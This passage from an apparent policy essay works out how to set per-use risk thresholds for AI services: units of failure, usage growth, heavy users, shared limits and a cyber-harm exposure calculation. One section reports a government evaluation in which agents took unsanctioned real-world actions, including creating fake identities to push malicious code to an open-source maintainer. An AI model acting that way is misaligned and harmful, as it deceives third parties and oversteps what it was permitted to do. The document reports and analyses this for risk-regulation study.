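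Rare signs are also hard to count. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. A system that wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 harmless messages would report a rate of 0.05% even if no user had suicidal thoughts. The company warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, so a later fall in the reported rate could reflect a better detector.

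More recently, OpenAI has said that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These rates are per response, so a conversation with 50 responses would contain 7 failures on average at the old rate, and one failure would occur in every two such conversations at the new rate. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real users, but a low failure rate per response can still mean frequent failures per conversation.

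#### Runs and actions in a UK test

For agents, a standard needs to define the event as carefully as the unit. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

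The failure rate can be reported as 8% of runs or as 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs. These agents would meet a standard that allowed 10 failures per 100 runs if a failure meant an affected run, but not if it meant an action. Counting runs treats an agent that does one forbidden thing the same as one that does ten. Counting actions requires deciding where one action ends. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and a strict count could record each identity and each message separately.

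Neither figure accounts for how long the agents worked, though an agent that runs all day has more opportunities to misbehave than one that stops after an hour. The average also doesn't describe any particular model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, and the other five models took none. Comparing the two models would require the number of runs for each.

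The figures can't serve as failure rates for ordinary use, whatever the unit. AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse in cyberattacks, in order to measure what the models could do.

### Requests and correct completions

A company can lower harm per request by making its system do less. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, examine this problem for costs. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a proposed way of comparing whole AI systems, including their human reviewers and the rules for when to consult them. The cost of a request has four parts:

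cost per request = running the model + retries + human review + expected cost of failures

The expected damage per request is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all kinds of failure. Dividing this sum by the share of requests that are completed correctly gives the expected damage per correct completion.

Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests correctly and costs 1 cent per request with one that completes 90% and costs 10 cents. Most operators would choose the second, even though the first costs a tenth as much per request and about half as much per correct completion (5 cents against 11). If a correct completion is worth $1, the second system yields a net 80 cents per request and the first yields 19. They therefore rank systems by net value and would report the cost per correct completion only alongside the completion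 rate.

The same division applies to harm. Suppose that a cautious health service seriously harms someone in 1 of 10 million requests but gives a correct, usable answer to only 20% of them. A bolder one harms someone in 1 of 5 million and answers 90%:

| Invented service | Harm per request | Usable answers | Harm per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 1 in 2 million |
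| Bold | 1 in 5 million | 90% | 1 in 4.5 million |

The cautious service is twice as safe per request but less than half as safe per usable answer. If its users rephrase their questions until they get an answer, they actually face this higher risk per answer, because they send about five requests for each usable answer and every request carries risk. Abbas and colleagues make the related point that costs can move from the company to the user when a system declines to answer.

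However, counting only completions penalises a system for correctly refusing a request, such as one to explain how to make a nerve agent, because a refusal doesn't count as a completion. A drafter can avoid this by excluding requests that the system ought to refuse, but someone then has to decide which those are. Publishing the completion rate alongside the harm per request is simpler and lets readers calculate the harm per completion.

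*RADE* also puts a price on some failures, such as a mistaken refund or wasted staff time, but not on others, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. Abbas and colleagues argue that adding a severity score to a sum of money would produce a number with no meaningful unit. For the failures they don't price, they set a maximum probability, and they compare the net value of systems only if the systems stay below it. This prevents a company from justifying an extra severe injury by saving on computing costs. They also want someone other than the operator to help set the maximum, since a higher maximum makes more products acceptable.

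This keeps severe harm from being hidden in an average, but the maximum applies to each request, so it doesn't prevent usage drift. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment shows how well companies could apply it. Its approach to severe failures would fit into a standard that also limits their yearly total.

### Harms that do not grow in proportion to use

Units that count ordinary use work poorly for measuring the risk of a single catastrophe or of harm that builds up in one person, because neither risk grows in proportion to use.

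#### A single catastrophe

Suppose a regulator tolerates a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that terrorists use a certain model to cause a pandemic. Dividing that chance by 500 million conversations a year gives a threshold of 1 in 5 trillion per conversation. No tester could observe such a rate. If use rises to 5 billion conversations a year, the same threshold permits a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, even if all the new users only want help with their homework. The risk depends on whether a few capable and malicious people can get what they need from the model, and hardly at all on the number of ordinary conversations.

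The model-year suits this harm better. The limit stays at 1 in 10,000 a year however popular the model becomes, and the developer has to show that the model still meets it when access widens. Model-years, unlike conversations, can still be counted after a developer releases the weights, although the count has no obvious end because people can keep running their copies.

The limit should cover all of a developer's models together, so that the developer cannot claim a new allowance for each version. A regulator who tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 for society as a whole would also have to divide that risk among developers.

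A separate limit also keeps a single large event visible. This matters to anyone who thinks 50 deaths in separate car accidents are not equivalent to 50 in one plane crash, a comparison Kunreuther and Slovic raise.

#### Harm that builds up in one person

The risk to a heavy user can grow faster than the hours spent. Digital Trends cites a Wall Street Journal report linking at least seven suicides to extended ChatGPT conversations, but cautions that these links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. A count of messages can miss such cases because, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains, a request may look harmless unless it is read alongside signs of distress from earlier in the conversation or from a different conversation days before.

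OpenAI responded by having a model write short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within long ones. Readers can't convert these percentages into failures per user without the starting rates. But the tests use a more suitable unit than the message, because they follow a person through a sequence of exchanges.

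Average use provides little information about the people most at risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that, according to the company, fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight. If 2% did so on the same day, they would account for 3.6 of the average 15 minutes, or about a quarter of all use.

Now suppose that a chatbot has a million users. Most spend 15 minutes a day on it and have a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious psychological harm in a year. Another 2% spend three hours a day and have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The heavy users spend 12 times as long but run 100 times the risk, so no single rate per hour describes both groups. (With hang-gliding it was the other way round, because practice made the pilots safer.)

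| Invented chatbot | Light users | Heavy users | Expected harms a year | Average risk per user-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 980,000 | 20,000 | 30 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Twice as many light users | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 1 in 50,000 |

The user-year is the right unit here, but only with a separate limit for heavy users. Without that limit, the company could lower its average risk by signing up people who hardly use the service, as the second row shows, while the risk to heavy users stayed at 1 in 1,000. Abbas and colleagues similarly want limits on severe failures to hold for each affected group.

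Fischhoff would ask whether the technology's benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Under his principle, benefits to millions of light users can't make up for risks that exceed the benefits for a heavy user. The principle also gives a reason not to apply the same threshold to everyone, since some people may use a chatbot for hours because it helps them.

Companies can count user-years from their accounts, but one person may use several services. Someone who spends an hour a day with each of three chatbots is a heavy user, though none of the three companies would recognise them as one. A regulator would have to survey users to find such people.

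## Estimate usage and derive the threshold from it

The regulator of the hypothetical health service has chosen the conversation as its unit, but it still has to decide how many conversations to assume. So far it has simply assumed 500 million a year. An estimate has to cover present use, growth, the heaviest users and other companies' services, each of which can change the threshold by a factor of three or more.

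### Present use

Only the company that runs a service can count every conversation, so everyone else has to estimate from the figures it publishes. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own records, gives 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. The share about health comes from the title of an article in The Decoder, *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*. Five per cent of 2,627 million is about 131 million health messages a day.

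Converting a number of messages into a number of conversations requires the average number of messages people send per conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 6 among 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. In WildChat, a public collection of chats from another company's service, the average was 1.7.

| Step | 6 messages per conversation | 1.7 messages per conversation |
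|---|---|---|
| Health messages a day | 131 million | 131 million |
| Health conversations a day | 22 million | 77 million |
| Health conversations a year | 8 billion | 28 billion |
| Threshold that would limit serious harms to 50 a year | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 560 million |

The donated histories are the better guide because they come from ChatGPT itself. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and these people may also have longer conversations. The 5% includes questions about medical bills and insurance, where a wrong answer seldom injures anyone. Press reports also disagree on the number of users. The Decoder reports that 40 million Americans use ChatGPT for medical questions every day, while The Independent's *Over 40 million people use ChatGPT daily for symptoms and health advice* gives the same number for the whole world.

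Estimated usage also depends on how use is counted. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' web browsing, counts 263,008 ChatGPT conversations in its sample. If a new session starts after an hour's break, the same browsing amounts to 409,133 sessions. A regulator who mistook sessions for conversations would overestimate the number of conversations by 56% and set the threshold about a third too low. The number of accounts is also an unreliable count of people because, as Chatterji and colleagues point out, one person may have two accounts, which makes a heavy user look like two lighter ones.

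OpenAI publishes regular usage statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of messages on each topic and ranks countries by messages per person. It excludes Codex, the company's coding tool, and accounts managed by organisations. Shares and rankings don't give total usage, so a regulator would need the power to demand that figure.

Outside estimates can then serve as a rough check. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports one from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that, in browsing records, the share of households that had ever tried ChatGPT rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% a year later. Over about the same year, weekly users worldwide more than tripled, according to Chatterji and colleagues. The browsing records cover only websites on home computers,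 and the share of households that have ever tried ChatGPT doesn't measure weekly use, so someone who relied on these records alone would have missed much of the growth.

### Growth

ChatGPT had just over 100 million weekly users a year after its launch in November 2022. It had 700 million by July 2025 and passed a billion less than four years after launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. If the health service grew tenfold, it would need a threshold ten times lower.

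Even that might not be enough, because people also tend to use a service more the longer they have it. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per user rose in every group of people who signed up at the same time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If the health service had ten times as many users and each held 50% more conversations, its threshold would have to fall by a factor of 15. In the year to June 2025, the number of ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold.

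A drafter can't assume that newer models will become safer fast enough to make up for this. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had a language model rate 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share rated high-risk rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The data can't show why the share changed, and the ratings measure risk, not injuries.

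#### Three ways to allow for growth

Suppose that use of the health service doubles every year, from 500 million conversations to 1 billion and then 2 billion. The regulator could derive the threshold from a forecast for the third year, which gives 1 in 40 million from the start. It could instead begin with 1 in 10 million and revise the threshold each year, using the previous year's count. Or it could keep 1 in 10 million and cap use at 500 million conversations. If the service just meets the threshold, the expected number of serious harms is:

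| Year | Demand for conversations | Threshold from forecast | Threshold revised yearly | Use capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 million | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 billion | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The forecast keeps the total within the limit only if it is right. If use tripled every year instead, the third year would bring 4.5 billion conversations and about 112 harms. If use stayed at 500 million, the company would have to meet a threshold four times stricter than necessary. Providers get their own forecasts wrong. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still just short in July 2026. A company has a reason to give its regulator a low forecast and its investors a high one, so the regulator should ask to see both.

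Yearly revision needs no forecast, but the threshold lags behind usage. If use doubles between counts, harm can reach twice the limit. With growth like that of ChatGPT's messages, harm would reach almost six times the limit by the end of a year. If growth were steady, revising every quarter would reduce the excess to about 55% of the limit. But a company can't redesign a medical service every three months, and it needs to know in advance what threshold it will have to meet.

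A cap is the only one of these methods that holds the total whatever happens to demand. In the third year, however, it would turn away 1.5 billion conversations, some of them with people who have nobody else to ask. The regulator could soften the cap by linking it to safety:

permitted use = total risk limit ÷ (demonstrated probability of harm × severity)

A company that showed a rate of 1 in 20 million could then hold a billion conversations a year. It could grow as fast as it could prove its service had become safer.

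For a service already open to the public, a usage forecast is probably the best starting point, as it was for the 1997 aviation commission. The forecast should be revised as soon as actual use exceeds it. A usage cap suits a new service better, because a new service has few users to turn away and little evidence of its safety.

### Heavy users

None of this limits the risk to any one person. For a small probability, that risk is:

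individual risk = probability of harm per conversation × the person's conversations in a year

At a risk of 1 in 10 million per conversation, someone who holds 100 conversations a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm that year. Someone who holds 3,000, or about eight a day, has a 3 in 10,000 chance. If the regulator decides that nobody should face a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 a year, the threshold has to fall to 1 in 30 million per conversation (1/10,000 ÷ 3,000).

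At that threshold, 500 million conversations would cause about 17 serious harms a year, a third of what the total risk limit allows. The individual limit is therefore stricter until use passes 1.5 billion conversations a year. Beyond that, the total risk limit requires a threshold below 1 in 30 million.

#### How unevenly people use AI

A hundred conversations a year is typical for an established ChatGPT user. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a median of about 0.25 conversations a day, or a little over 90 a year, across all subjects. Only 7.7% of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected were about health, so a typical user might ask about health seven or eight times a year. A person who consults a health service 100 times is a regular user by comparison.

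Usage varies widely from person to person. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed the complete histories of the 1,252 people in the same project. The median was 60 conversations, but a minority with far more raised the mean to 162. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more. Karnam and colleagues, who had excluded light users, found a mean of 461 and a standard deviation of 531. These histories cover up to three years, and both groups consist of people recruited online for payment, so the figures are better evidence of how unevenly use is distributed than of how much people use ChatGPT.

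Use can be much more concentrated than that. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users held a single conversation. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 2% of the WildChat users who wrote fiction accounted for more than 80% of the conversations. WildChat identifies users by IP address, which can split one person into several or merge several into one, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

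Professional tools show a smaller gap. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) studied an AI tool that searches patients' records. The most intensive fifth of its users ran a median of 5 tasks per day of use, compared with 2 for everyone else. But 12% of these intensive users were active on only one day. A company that multiplied a person's busiest day by 365 would overstate their yearly use, so it should count each person's conversations over the whole year.

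None of these studies shows how many people hold 3,000 health conversations a year. The regulator has to decide how far up the distribution its protection should reach, as EPA did when it assumed an intake of drinking water that about 90% of adults stay below. That decision determines which limit matters:

| Heaviest user the regulator protects | Threshold from the individual limit | Threshold from the total risk limit | Stricter limit |
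|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | Total |
| 1,000 conversations a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | Equal |
| 3,000 conversations a year | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 10 million | Individual |

The company could also keep the threshold at 1 in 10 million and cap each user at 1,000 conversations a year. That would formally satisfy the individual limit, but it might cut off people with chronic illnesses, who could need the advice most. Extra checks on heavy users' conversations would do less harm than a cap.

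#### When the conversations are not equally dangerous

The calculation assumes that a heavy user's conversations are as safe as anyone else's. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's health study, about one conversation in five was rated high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of users in each country had at least one such conversation. Users who asked about health had 21 health conversations on average. If every user had 21, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being high-risk, 99% of users would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The actual share is lower, probably because many people asked only a few questions and because risky conversations cluster among the same users.

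They also had the model rate 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a profile of what the user had revealed earlier, such as an illness or a medicine. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were now rated unsafe for the person asking. Advice on fasting, for example, may be safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer.

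The regulator can allow for this by dividing the threshold again. If the heaviest users' conversations are twice as dangerous as the average, an average risk of 1 in 30 million per conversation leaves those users with a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. Reducing their risk to 1 in 10,000 would require an average of 1 in 60 million. A separate threshold for people whose history reveals a serious illness would be more precise, but the company would have to read and keep more of their medical information.

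#### Is 1 in 10,000 a year strict?

Other regulators' limits offer some comparison. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *The Safety Threshold*, Korchevskiy lists US and European limits on the risk of fatal disease, usually cancer, and warns that the EPA's limits are for lifetime risk, not annual risk.

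Suppose, as before, that one in ten serious harms is fatal. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 serious harms then allows 1 death in 100,000 heavy users a year, or 4.5 in 10,000 over 45 years. NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 over the same period for carcinogens at work. The US Supreme Court held that workers should not have to tolerate a risk above 1 in 1,000. The health service's limit therefore lies between two limits for workers, who are paid for their exposure, and is far looser than the European Union's limit of 1 in a million for the general population. A drafter who copied NIOSH's number but treated it as yearly would permit 45 times the risk that NIOSH does.

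### Several providers under one limit

If the regulator tolerates 50 serious harms a year from all AI health advice, competing services have to share that allowance. Suppose five companies each hold 500 million conversations a year. An equal share is 10 harms, so each company needs a threshold of 10 ÷ 500 million, or 1 in 50 million. The threshold is stricter because total use is higher, and the number of companies alone doesn't change it. If the five had split the original 500 million conversations equally, each would have 100 million conversations and an allowance of 10 harms, so the threshold would still be 1 in 10 million.

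Sharing is harder when the companies differ in size. Suppose that one holds 2 billion conversations and four hold 125 million each:

| How the regulator divides 50 harms | Large company | Each small company |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, 10 each | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 12.5 million |
| In proportion to use, 40 and 2.5 each | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million |

Equal shares help newcomers, but they let a small company's advice be 16 times as dangerous as the large one's, which the small company's users have no reason to accept. Shares in proportion to use protect all users equally, but they make each company's threshold depend on its competitors' use. If the large company doubled its use to 4 billion conversations, recalculating the shares would lower the threshold to 1 in 90 million for all five companies, including the four that had not changed.

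The regulator can prevent this by fixing the shares for several years. The large company would then have to offset its own growth by reaching 1 in 100 million (40 ÷ 4 billion), while the small ones stayed at 1 in 50 million. A company entering the market later would have no share, so the regulator would have to reserve some of the allowance, much as water regulators do with the relative source contribution.

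For an individual limit, however, the regulator should count a heavy user's conversations across all services and apply the resulting threshold to each service. If a person divides 3,000 conversations a year among five services that each carry a risk of 1 in 30 million per conversation, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the same as if they had used only one. Dividing the individual limit by five as well would adjust for multiple services twice.

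### What happens when an input changes tenfold

With both limits in place, the regulator uses whichever calculation gives the lower probability:

per-use threshold = the smaller of total risk limit ÷ (assumed use × severity) and individual limit ÷ heavy user's conversations

For the single health service, the result is 1 in 30 million. The table gives the new threshold when one input changes and the others stay the same:

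| Input | Starting value | Threshold if ten times higher | Threshold if ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk limit | 50 harms a year | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Assumed use | 500 million conversations a year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Severity, as the weight of each harm in the total | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Individual limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 300 million |
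| Heavy user's conversations | 3,000 a year | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Services of this size under one total limit | 1 | 1 in 100 million | Not applicable |

No input changes the threshold tenfold in both directions. Raising the total risk limit to 500 harms has no effect, because the individual limit is already stricter. Lowering it to 5 harms makes the threshold only about three times stricter, because the total risk limit has to fall partway before it becomes stricter than the individual one. A drafter who tests an input in only one direction could easily conclude that it doesn't matter.

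The individual limit also restrains one kind of offset. If the regulator raised the total risk limit to 500 and assumed use to 5 billion, the total would again permit 1 in 10 million, but the threshold would stay at 1 in 30 million. But an offset can also occur within the individual limit. If a regulator had assumed that a heavy user has 300 conversations a year and tolerated a risk of 1 in 100,000, it could correct the number of conversations to 3,000 and raise the tolerated risk to 1 in 10,000, and the threshold would stay at 1 in 30 million. Washington's governor proposed the same pair of changes for people who eat a lot of fish.

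### Should the total limit grow with use?

So far we have treated 50 serious harms a year as fixed, although a growing service may also do more good. The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts* describes US users who live at least half an hour's drive from a hospital. Seven in ten health queries arrive outside office hours. The article seems to count the 600,000 among messages about health insurance, so it doesn't show that this many people needed a doctor, but some of them surely had no other source of advice when they asked.

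A fixed total can also penalize a safer service for growing. Suppose the health service, which harms 1 user in 10 million, takes over 500 million conversations from a rival that harms 1 user in 2 million. Their combined harm falls from 300 a year to 100, but the health service's share rises from 50 to 100 and exceeds its limit. A common limit for all providers would avoid this particular mistake, because moving people to a safer service would free part of the allowance.

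A more basic argument for letting the total grow applies when a service can harm only the people who choose to use it. A user's balance of risk and benefit then doesn't change when a million others sign up, and an individual limit already protects that user. Refusing the next person a service that is worth the risk, only because many others have found it worthwhile too, is hard to justify to that person.

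That argument fails when the harm falls on someone else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention a case in which ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant, who hadn't chosen to use the service. They also note that a missing referral does the most harm where doctors are hard to reach, so the people with the most to gain from the advice may also be harmed most when it fails. Regulators in other industries account for such differences. According to Koessler and colleagues, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools and hospitals.

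More use also doesn't prove more benefit. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Some of those suggestions will have been useful, but if the total limit rose with every conversation, a company could raise it by having its model propose another question at the end of each answer. To tie the limit to benefits, a regulator would have to measure them directly, for instance by checking how often the service sent someone to hospital in time.

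The regulator doesn't have to choose between a fixed total and one that grows in step with use. It could set:

new limit = old limit × (new use ÷ old use)^a

With a = 0 the limit stays fixed, and with a = 1 it grows as fast as use. If use rises tenfold from 500 million conversations, the results are:

| Value of a | Total risk limit | Threshold from the total risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 harms a year | 1 in 100 million |
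| 0.5 | 158 harms a year | 1 in 32 million |
| 1 | 500 harms a year | 1 in 10 million |

The regulator sets a according to how much of the growth in use it believes is growth in benefit. A value above zero is defensible for harm to users if the company can show that new users gain about as much as earlier ones did. For harm to people who never used the service, the regulator should start from zero and require the company to justify anything higher.

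## Count restricted access as reduced exposure: a cyber-risk calculation

A company can also lower exposure by restricting who may use its model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. In April 2026, the company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair important software. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper, offers a way to calculate how much such a restriction reduces harm. By its central estimate, a company that wanted to keep the added harm from cybercrime below $1 billion a year would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

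### From attacks to dollars

The calculation uses this formula:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × probability of success × harm per successful attack

This is the identity behind the per-use threshold, with attacks in place of conversations. The paper's authors divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals in tier 1 to states in tier 5. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attacks people would attempt if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were public. They assume, for example, that criminals already make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details and that the model would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is:

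16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

All ten kinds together total $67.9 billion, almost 14% of the $500 billion that the authors take as the present cost of cybercrime.

They then multiply the harm by an exposure multiplier for the release condition, with public access set at 1:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
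| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights get a higher multiplier than public access because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools. The multiplier for vetted users varies so much because identity checks stop some attackers far better than others. An unskilled criminal will rarely pass them, but a state can set up a company that looks like a legitimate customer. The tiers work out as follows:

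| Attacker tier | Added harm with public access | Multiplier for vetted access | Added harm with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least skilled) | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| 2 | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| 3 | $18 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| 4 | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| 5 (states) | $0.01 billion | 0.09 | $1 million |
| Total | $67.9 billion | 0.0047 on average | $316 million |

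### Trading tolerated harm for access

To find out how much access a limit allows, the authors divide the limit by the harm that public access would cause:

permitted exposure = tolerated harm ÷ added harm with public access

A limit of $1 billion a year allows 1.5% of public exposure (1 ÷ 67.9), and halving the limit to $500 million halves the allowed exposure to 0.74%. Vetted access, with an average multiplier of 0.47%, would meet both limits.

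A regulator that halves the limit expects the company to halve its exposure. But if the company had estimated its exposure at 1.4%, it could comply by revising the estimate to 0.7% and leaving access unchanged. The more optimistic multiplier would offset the stricter limit. A real improvement in identity checks would produce the same number, so the regulator has to know where the multiplier comes from.

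The multipliers here come from the authors' own judgement. The authors call them "uncited author priors", meaning starting guesses without a source, and say nobody should treat them as measured properties of any safeguard.

### The $500 billion baseline

The present cost of cybercrime has a source, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, but it is also very uncertain. They estimate $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. For the business figure, they took a UK survey in which fewer than 80 large companies gave cost data, tripled the cost of each company's worst incident to allow for the others, and scaled the result up to the world economy. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure in the July paper rises and falls in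 proportion:

| Present cost of cybercrime | Added harm with public access | Exposure allowed by a $1 billion limit | Exposure allowed by a $500 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | 0.74% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% | 0.37% |

Under the same limit, a company that chose the bottom of the interval could give ten times as much access as one that chose the top.

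Regulators also couldn't check compliance by watching total damage. A $1 billion increase is only 0.2% of $500 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that damage data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI.

The July paper sets the values for the ten kinds of attack so that they add up to $500 billion. Some of the results look implausible. One row implies 1.2 successful attacks a year costing $10 billion each, which is the high-end estimate of the damage from WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017. The two kinds of ransomware attack, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data, account for $155 billion a year.

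Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for a single scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Ten ransomware groups make 200 attacks each, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $800,000 of harm, or about $102 million a year in total. The researchers checked this estimate against the attackers' likely incomes and against global ransom payments, which one firm put at $813 million in 2024. Harm in their scenario is about five times the ransom, and applying that ratio to the $813 million gives roughly $4 billion a year, far less than $155 billion. The comparison is crude because payments are hard to trace and many victims don't pay, but it shows why each kind of attack needs its own evidence.

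### What Mythos Preview adds

For the more skilled attacks in tier 3, the calculation uses a success probability of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI, which ran the test, had earlier reported 3 out of 10, and Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that nobody was defending the test networks. Multiplying estimates for each stage of such an attack instead gives 8.4%, and the sevenfold gap is left as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

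The total changes so little because most of it doesn't depend on that test. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion, nearly all from simple, high-volume crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore restrict even that model to 2% of public exposure. Either many older models should never have been public under this limit, or the estimates for simple crime are too high.

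Reported losses offer a rough comparison. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), Americans and others reported $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, of which $893 million, or about 4%, involved AI. At that share, all AI systems together would account for $20 billion of the $500 billion, less than a third of what the calculation assigns to one model. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and some of the fraud would have happened without it.

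The calculation also leaves out some harm because it counts only extra attacks, although existing attackers could use the model too. If the success rate of the 80 million existing attempts to steal login details rose from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion a year. The paper acknowledges that the total may also be too low because autonomous systems could launch far more attacks than you would expect from the number of human attackers.

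### Defensive uses, set at zero

A model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders fix them, but the authors set this benefit at zero. To test the assumption, they suppose that defensive AI prevents part of the harm in tiers 1 and 2, where they consider it most mature:

| Share of harm prevented in tiers 1 and 2 | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
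| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Mosk has since measured some effects of giving defenders early access. Firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

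The number of exploited flaws did not change, however, so the share fell largely because firms disclosed more flaws. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented damage. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that participating organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, but Anthropic hasn't published how severe they were or how many the organisations fixed. None of these figures is a dollar amount that could be subtracted from the harm.

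A restriction also keeps out some defenders. In a paper quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules on Who Gets Early Access* (2026), Chernow, a policy executive at the US cable company, and her colleagues warn that ad hoc access may leave "entire segments of critical infrastructure" vulnerable. Calculating net harm would require a second set of multipliers for defenders, because a restriction that admits 1% of attackers might admit 5% of defenders or 80%.

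### A yearly total and a limit for one incident

The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, a Californian law that counts damage from a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. The paper says it uses the legal figure only to indicate an order of magnitude.

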